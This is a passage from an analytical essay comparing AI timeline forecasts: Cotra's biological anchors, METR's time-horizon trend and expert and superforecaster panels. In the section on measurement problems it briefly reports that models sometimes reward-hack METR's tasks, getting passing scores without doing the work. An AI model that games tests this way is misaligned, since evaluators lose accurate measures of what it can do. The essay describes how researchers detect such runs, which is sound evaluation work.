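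Cotra's mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch estimated about 200%, a threefold improvement. Including the growth in computing power, effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to train a network to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress toward a transformative system, because researchers cannot yet aim directly at one as they can at a well-defined test. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of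 the model.

A rough calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 used 10²³ operations and 3 × 10³⁴ were needed, the figure for the anchor she thought most likely. If computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 30% more efficient each year, the gap would close around 2037. If their efficiency tripled each year instead, it would close around 2031. Crox's more careful recalculation of Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers gave 2030.

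The error in algorithmic progress therefore accounts for only about six years in this simplified version. Much of the remaining gap to 2050 probably comes from Cotra's assumption that growth would slow. She also capped algorithmic improvement, at 1,000-fold by 2100 for her most likely anchor. At threefold a year, algorithms would reach that cap in a little over six years, so they may already have improved by about as much as she allowed for the whole century.

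There are two reasons for caution about these corrected dates. Epoch's figure covers efficiency gains in training the kinds of models developers already build, and Cotra pointed out in 2020 that these gains might not apply to a transformative system. The growth also can't continue indefinitely. At her corrected hardware price, a run that reached the medium-length anchor in 2031 would cost around $8 billion, which large companies could pay. A run that reached the evolution anchor at the same pace, in about 2037, would cost around $4 trillion.

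If both growth rates held through 2026, the largest training run this year used about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, equivalent to 1.5 × 10²⁹ with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median, so the run's failure to produce transformative AI is evidence against that anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5% weight. The short-example anchor is still about 70 times higher than the run's 2020 equivalent.

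### Do brains tell us what training needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that the whole method was flawed because the number of operations a brain performs is a measure of the computation needed to run a mind that already exists. The computation needed for training depends on how efficiently a learning algorithm can find such a mind, which can't be learned from the brain. Likewise, nobody in 1890 could have used the energy a bird uses in flight to work out how many failed prototypes it would take to build an airplane. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. As Alexander paraphrased him, someone will publish a biological estimate that AGI is 30 years away even when it is two years away.

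Cotra's numbers support part of this objection. The brain comparison sets the size of the network, but the length of a training example comes from a guess about what the system has to learn. Depending on that guess, the estimated computing requirement ranges from 10³¹ to 10³⁸.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard, but replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on the date. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a search with that much computation can succeed. Cotra gave reasons to think engineers could do it with far less. One was that AlphaStar learned to play a complicated strategy game using less computation than evolution used in one second, while the first animals with neurons were something like tiny jellyfish. She gave a 90% chance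 that evolution's total computation or less would be enough.

An upper limit of 10⁴¹ operations is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines will need impossibly large amounts of computation. It is less useful for choosing between 2030 and 2050, because it is compatible with both.

Alexander defends the model differently, arguing that its estimates barely change if we drop every anchor except the brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours or days. This shows that the strange anchors did little harm, but the one he keeps still depends on the brain. His stronger evidence is that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computation and more efficient algorithms, as Cotra assumed. As of February 2026, he saw no new method of the kind Yudkowsky had predicted. The closest was the 2024 shift to models that reason at length before answering, which he thought too small to count.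 So far, Yudkowsky's claim that 2050 was too late looks better supported than his reason for it.

Neither side can cite a direct test, because the anchors imply very little about what AI should be able to do before it reaches the computing power needed for transformative AI. The framework implied that the best models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and less capable than mice, and Cotra thought this was not obviously wrong. But as she recognized in 2022, nobody knows how well mice would write code if people had bred them for it over thousands of years.

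## Extending a measured trend in METR's time horizon

Cotra's framework offers little that can be checked before transformative AI arrives. METR instead measures what each new model can do now, on a scale that runs from seconds to days of human work, and extends the trend. Its chart is one of the most widely shared in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, and the project uses it as an input to its own models.

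A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

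Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies about 8 hours. A computer scores every task.

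The researchers paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, with tools such as a command line. A run counted as a success if it reached the score that the human professionals had aimed for. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

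chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

The software fits the horizon and β, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86. The curve gives it a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 80% on a 12-minute task and 20% on a five-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

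A 50% chance on the curve is usually an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR tested it. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the starting year matters

The researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

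Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and projected that AI would reach a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work, in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that most of their uncertainty lay outside this interval, because the trend could change and real work might differ from their tests. They also noted that o3 was well above the trend line. Using only models from 2024, they estimated a doubling time of 143 days, but they had little confidence in the recent trend because it was based on so few models.

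In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it was still about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old measurements for the earliest models. The horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year with a doubling time of 207 days, about 7-fold with 131 days, and about 17-fold with 89 days.

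The answers differ because progress was uneven. Between February 2019 and March 2023, the longest horizon rose from 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes, nearly seven doublings of about seven months each. It then barely moved for a year. Claude 3 Opus, which the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 320 minutes, more than six doublings of about 100 days each. A trend line that starts in 2019 averages over all three periods, one that starts in 2023 includes the flat year, and one that starts in 2024 begins just after it.

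The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. On the new tasks, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall.

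### Testing the extrapolation

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes, on February 24, 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on February 5, 2026. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have doubled 1.67 times in that period, so a forecaster would have expected it to reach about 3.2 hours. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other doubling times and with o3 as the starting point. o3 came out in April 2025 and had a horizon of 121 minutes on the new tasks.

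| Doubling time | Models behind it | Published | Forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Since 2019 | 2025 | 3.2 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 only | 2025 | 5.4 hours | 8.4 hours |
| About 4 months | 2024 only | July 2025 | 7.1 hours | 10.8 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | January 2026 | 6.2 hours | 9.6 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2026 | 14.8 hours | 20.1 hours |

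Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. That implies the time horizon doubled every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The trend of doubling every 207 days would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, about 13 months after Opus 4.6 arrived.

Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the 89-day doubling time comes closest to Opus 4.6's measured time horizon, but it hardly counts as a forecast. METR published that figure a week before Opus 4.6 came out and calculated it from models released during most of the year being forecast. Of the 207-day, 131-day and 89-day figures, METR published only the 207-day one in 2025, and the forecast from that figure was too low by a factor of nearly four.

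Readers had warning that the headline doubling time might be too long. The paper that reported it also gave a 143-day figure, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. An extrapolation from o3 using the four-month figure would have been only about an hour short, while one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet using the headline figure would have been almost nine hours short. Both could fairly be called extensions of METR's trend, so a forecaster who wants credit for an extrapolation should write down the starting point and the slope in advance.

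Starting again from Opus 4.6, a horizon of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away. If each doubling takes 207 days, the trend reaches that horizon in about April 2028, which is earlier than the range that Kwa and colleagues gave. If each takes 131 days, the date is June 2027, and if each takes 89 days, it is January 2027.

### Running out of long tasks

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which includes every forecast in the table except 3.2 hours. The result counts against the slowest forecast but doesn't show which of the faster ones was best.

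The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, there are too few failures to show where success drops to 50%. The January revision raised the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

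Small errors in the measured success rate also move the horizon more than they used to. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% success and 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80%, a 14-fold gap. That corresponds to a β of about 0.53, a much flatter curve than in the earlier example. An error of five percentage points near the 50% crossing would move the horizon by almost half on this curve, compared with about a quarter on the steeper one.

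In March 2026 METR found such an error in its own use of regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce. A stronger penalty flattens the curve, and for a model that succeeds on most tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12.

Cheating creates a similar problem. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide whether to change the scores. Whether to count a run as a failure or a success, or leave it out, is partly a matter of judgment. With a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, changing that decision for a few percent of the runs could raise or lower the time horizon by hours.

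Forecasters therefore can't be sure that a future horizon will be measured well enough to settle a question. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave a 68% chance on average that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, provided METR was still reporting something comparable. They thought there was only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. Leaving out the unreliable values means extrapolating from models that are no longer the best. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect software companies, does this when it follows METR's rule and drops every model above 16 hours before extending the line to a workweek, a month and a year.

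### Is an hour always the same distance?

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested this by varying the assumed human times. Errors as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

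An error that grows with task length would change the slope, though. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

Each tenfold increase in human time may also not be an equal step for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, and compared this with how long the task took people. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

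This probably explains part of the fast growth in 2024, when leading models were crossing that easy stretch. It can't explain the growth over the following year, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already past 30 minutes, and it still grew twelvefold by Opus 4.6.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, so claims that AI is improving exponentially have no firm meaning. This is a good reason to distrust statements about how much AI progress in general is speeding up. It is less damaging to a forecast that a model will reach a 167-hour horizon by a certain date, because that depends only on the measured trend continuing, whether or not the steps are equal.

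### Half the time is not reliably

METR publishes 80% horizons because most employers would not keep a worker who failed half of the time, and forecasting panels have made predictions about these horizons. As of 2025, the 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, so the ratio between them seemed stable. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 14 times its 80% horizon, which suggests that the ratio had started to change and that forecasts made for one may not carry over to the other.

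METR gives no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Calculating one from the existing data doesn't work either, because the answer depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. With METR's own curve, its first figures for Opus 4.6 imply a 99% horizon of about 9 seconds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that the chance of success may instead halve each time a task gets longer by a fixed amount. Under that assumption, the model's 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would imply a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes.

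### Tests and real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although performance improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. The human comparison also makes the models look better than they would against people who know the code. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

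Progress may also be fastest where it is easiest to measure. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A computer can also check the answers to METR's tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, takes up this problem. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set includes far longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did less well where judgment mattered. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

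Figures from inside AI companies can be compared more directly with METR's curves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a model from February, would give about 70% for the shorter tasks and 60% for the longer ones.

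We can fit METR's formula to OpenAI's numbers by treating every task in a group as having the same length, near the middle of the group's range. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours and 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changes, from about 13 minutes to 16, though these estimates extend the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data. The calculation is crude, and OpenAI's researchers may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved.

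In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes a stronger claim from this kind of data, arguing that horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google are far below what people extrapolate from METR's chart, and that the gap is growing. At 80% success, OpenAI's numbers seem to support him. At 50%, they support only the first part of his claim, since about two hours is much less than twelve, but a doubling time of five months is normal by METR's standards. Extending METR's line therefore looks more useful for forecasting the pace of improvement than the date when AI can take over a researcher's work.

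Kwa and colleagues expected the trend to speed up as developers trained models to act on their own and eventually used AI to do AI research, but they thought limits on computing power could slow it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

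### Erdil's case against extending trends

In the same month that METR published its paper, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, raised a more fundamental objection to extrapolation. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he argues that forecasters who start from what AI can do now will expect future systems to be better versions of present ones, and will miss abilities that don't exist yet.

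Erdil gives several examples. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could only do what programmers could spell out in rules, which deep learning soon disproved. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for a better language model, but that much of the gain will come from tasks AI can't do at all today.

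For those tasks, Erdil would reason from their difficulty. The human brain learns to do them with 10²⁴ operations, the starting point of Cotra's lifetime anchor. AI companies already have that much computing power and as much data as a person sees, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit that Erdil takes from physics. Developers had already used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations and would probably use about 1,000 times as many by 2030.

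Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, counting in powers of ten. That range covers 15 powers of ten, and a thousandfold increase covers three, so the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10% because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

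This number depends on an upper limit that nobody can measure, much as Cotra's did. The 20% becomes 27% with her estimate for all of evolution, 10⁴¹, and 50% with 10³⁶. The method also makes no predictions that we can check before 2030, whereas extending METR's line gave a forecast for February 2026 that we could check, and it was wrong.

METR's measure also avoids much of what Erdil criticizes. He worries about extrapolating from tests on which current systems score close to zero, because a straight line then puts success decades away. A time horizon gives even a very weak model a place on the scale. GPT-2 could not do any hour-long task, but its 2-second horizon began a trend that reached an hour six years later. Erdil also concedes that extending trends is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, as it could with short programming tasks in 2025.

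His objection is stronger for kinds of work outside METR's tests. He recommends asking how much data exists for a task and how hard it is to tell a machine whether it has succeeded. Those questions would lead a forecaster to expect the pattern METR found in November 2026, with fast progress on work that a computer can check and weaker results on work that needs judgment. He also expected AI to master scientific reasoning before physical skills, because evolution has had much longer to refine how people see and move. Consistent with this, the survey researchers' dates were too late for mathematics and too early for laundry.

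## Forecasting panels of experts and superforecasters

Extending METR's trend line gives a forecast based on one kind of test. A panel of people can weigh that trend against everything else they know, including reasons it might break. The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Philip Tetlock, has run two large projects of this kind, asking specialists and superforecasters the same questions so that it can compare the two groups once the answers are known.

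### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, compared reasons, revised their forecasts and wrote up the main arguments on each side. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good predictions that both groups could agree on.

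The institute paid for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. It couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so for questions with deadlines after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant gave her own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately earned the most. This rewards careful thought about how a reasonable person would answer, but it also rewards knowing the opinions of one's peers.

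In the tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. The AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%.

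### Why nobody changed their mind

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had a financial incentive to persuade.

The two groups disagreed more about what AGI would do than about whether it would arrive in time to do harm. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which left a sixfold gap. Many participants thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others thought extinction could come from engineered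 pathogens, or from an AI that people had put in charge of critical systems.

Who joined the tournament and who dropped out probably affected the results too. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who give up months of spare time to argue about extinction are more likely than their colleagues to take the subject seriously. One superforecaster in the tournament, which closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, wrote that many of his peers saw recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

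People who were better at predicting other participants' answers also gave lower probabilities of extinction. The institute suggested that readers might give these people more weight if the skill carries over to predicting events, which nobody has shown for long-range questions. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting one another's answers, but they were no better at predicting the experts' answers. They are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may only come from knowing each other well.

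In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. The institute asked them to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is more useful than further debate because both sides can check the answers.

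### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates and found that the format of a question can matter far more than who answers it. When it asked for a percentage, the median answers were a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In another survey, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "1 in X", after giving them reference points such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become president of the United States. The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

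A 2% probability is 600,000 times as high as 1 in 30 million. Hardly anyone can believe both, so most of these people had no definite probability in mind.

The second survey changed both the format and the examples. A list that runs from a coin flip to the odds of becoming president may lower people's answers, just as a percentage box may raise them. So the result doesn't show that 1 in 30 million is closer to what people really think.

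Nobody tried the second format on the tournament's own participants. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller could still substantially change a figure such as 3%. The experts may also have been anchored by the tournament's background material, which listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%. The format may also have affected the 5% in AI Impacts' survey, which asks for percentages too.

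### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute graded them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH, which has competition problems; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025.

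| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. Each outcome favors the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the questions were independent. Better language models drove all four results, so the combined evidence is closer to what a single question would provide.

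The Olympiad result also comes from a biased sample. The question was open-ended, asking for a year, and the institute could grade it in 2025 only because AI had succeeded early. The other three questions don't have this problem, and their results point in the same direction.

Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. This is partly because experts forecast faster change than superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million,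 but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better record on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI.

Experts and superforecasters both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

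The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risk by 2100, so these results give no reason to prefer an estimate of 3% for AI extinction to one of 0.38%.

### A pilot on faster AI research

In 2025 the institute worked with METR to find out what these groups thought would happen if AI began to automate AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes the pilot, with 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters.

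The main question was the probability that effective computation, which accounts for both bigger training runs and better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for recent progress, it grew a millionfold in total. To match that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

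The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The organizers then asked both groups to suppose tests had shown AI doing better than people at open-ended, month-long research projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would be able to do such projects. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

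The superforecasters and experts agreed on the speed of progress but not on its consequences. The organizers asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median superforecaster gave each event a probability of less than 0.5%, and the median expert more than 18%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that progress had become three or ten times faster. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the economy. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow any effects.

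METR warns that these results are only suggestive. There were only 18 participants, and their forecasts sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two people could have changed a median a lot. The acceleration question is also hard to settle because it depends on how capable a hypothetical panel of experts would judge two models to be.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

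The tournament collected forecasts once, and some were out of date within weeks. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

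Each wave has five or six forecasting questions. Panelists give a probability for a yes-or-no event. For a quantity, they usually give a median and the values they think the result has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. They see the resolution criteria and, where possible, past data. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and adds prizes for accuracy. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90.

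Like AI Impacts' results, the institute's could be biased by who doesn't answer. Of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists of experts, 280 (7%) took part. In the first wave, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people on its initial list, and only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to match the list, and their main results hardly changed. Reweighting corrects for the traits they measured, but not for any difference in opinion between lab researchers who had 44 minutes to spare and those who were too busy.

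In the early waves, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. For instance, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups, but people within each group disagreed widely. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between people, and the rest from the uncertainty each person expressed about their own answer.

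### When the panel is the judge

Some questions can't be settled by an outside measurement. For one of these, the 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. LEAP instead uses intersubjective resolution, in which the panel's later judgment decides the answer.

In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant with few abilities beyond those of 2025. In the rapid one, it can write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days and outcompete any human software engineer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match when asked in December 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario.

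When the institute published its report in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Critics objected that panelists had given a vote share, not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure progress will be moderate but expects 23 of 100 panelists to call it rapid anyway. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will become so powerful that all 100 call progress rapid, and that otherwise none will. Both should answer 23%, but the first thinks the rapid scenario has no chance.

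The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording within weeks. The finding now reads that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. We can treat the 23% only as the chance that a randomly chosen panelist will choose that scenario. It equals the chance of rapid progress only if the panelists will all agree and be right.

Intersubjective resolution lets panels forecast things that people care about but can't measure. The drawback is that panelists must predict both what AI will do and what the panel will think of it. If panelists are slow to accept that a milestone has passed, the question resolves late. A panelist who wants the accuracy prize also has a reason to forecast her colleagues' opinions even where she thinks they are wrong.

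### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and published the answers in June. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor.

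This is a demanding standard. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would not meet it if it fell short in one other desk job, and an unreleased system wouldn't count however capable it was. But a footnote to the announcement describes a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Under that wording, a system might qualify even if it fell short in a few occupations.

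Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Those dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that chance included, the experts' forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%). The forecast reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Combining two medians this way is only approximate, but a report that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050 gives a date about seven years too early.

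### Panel medians and what happened

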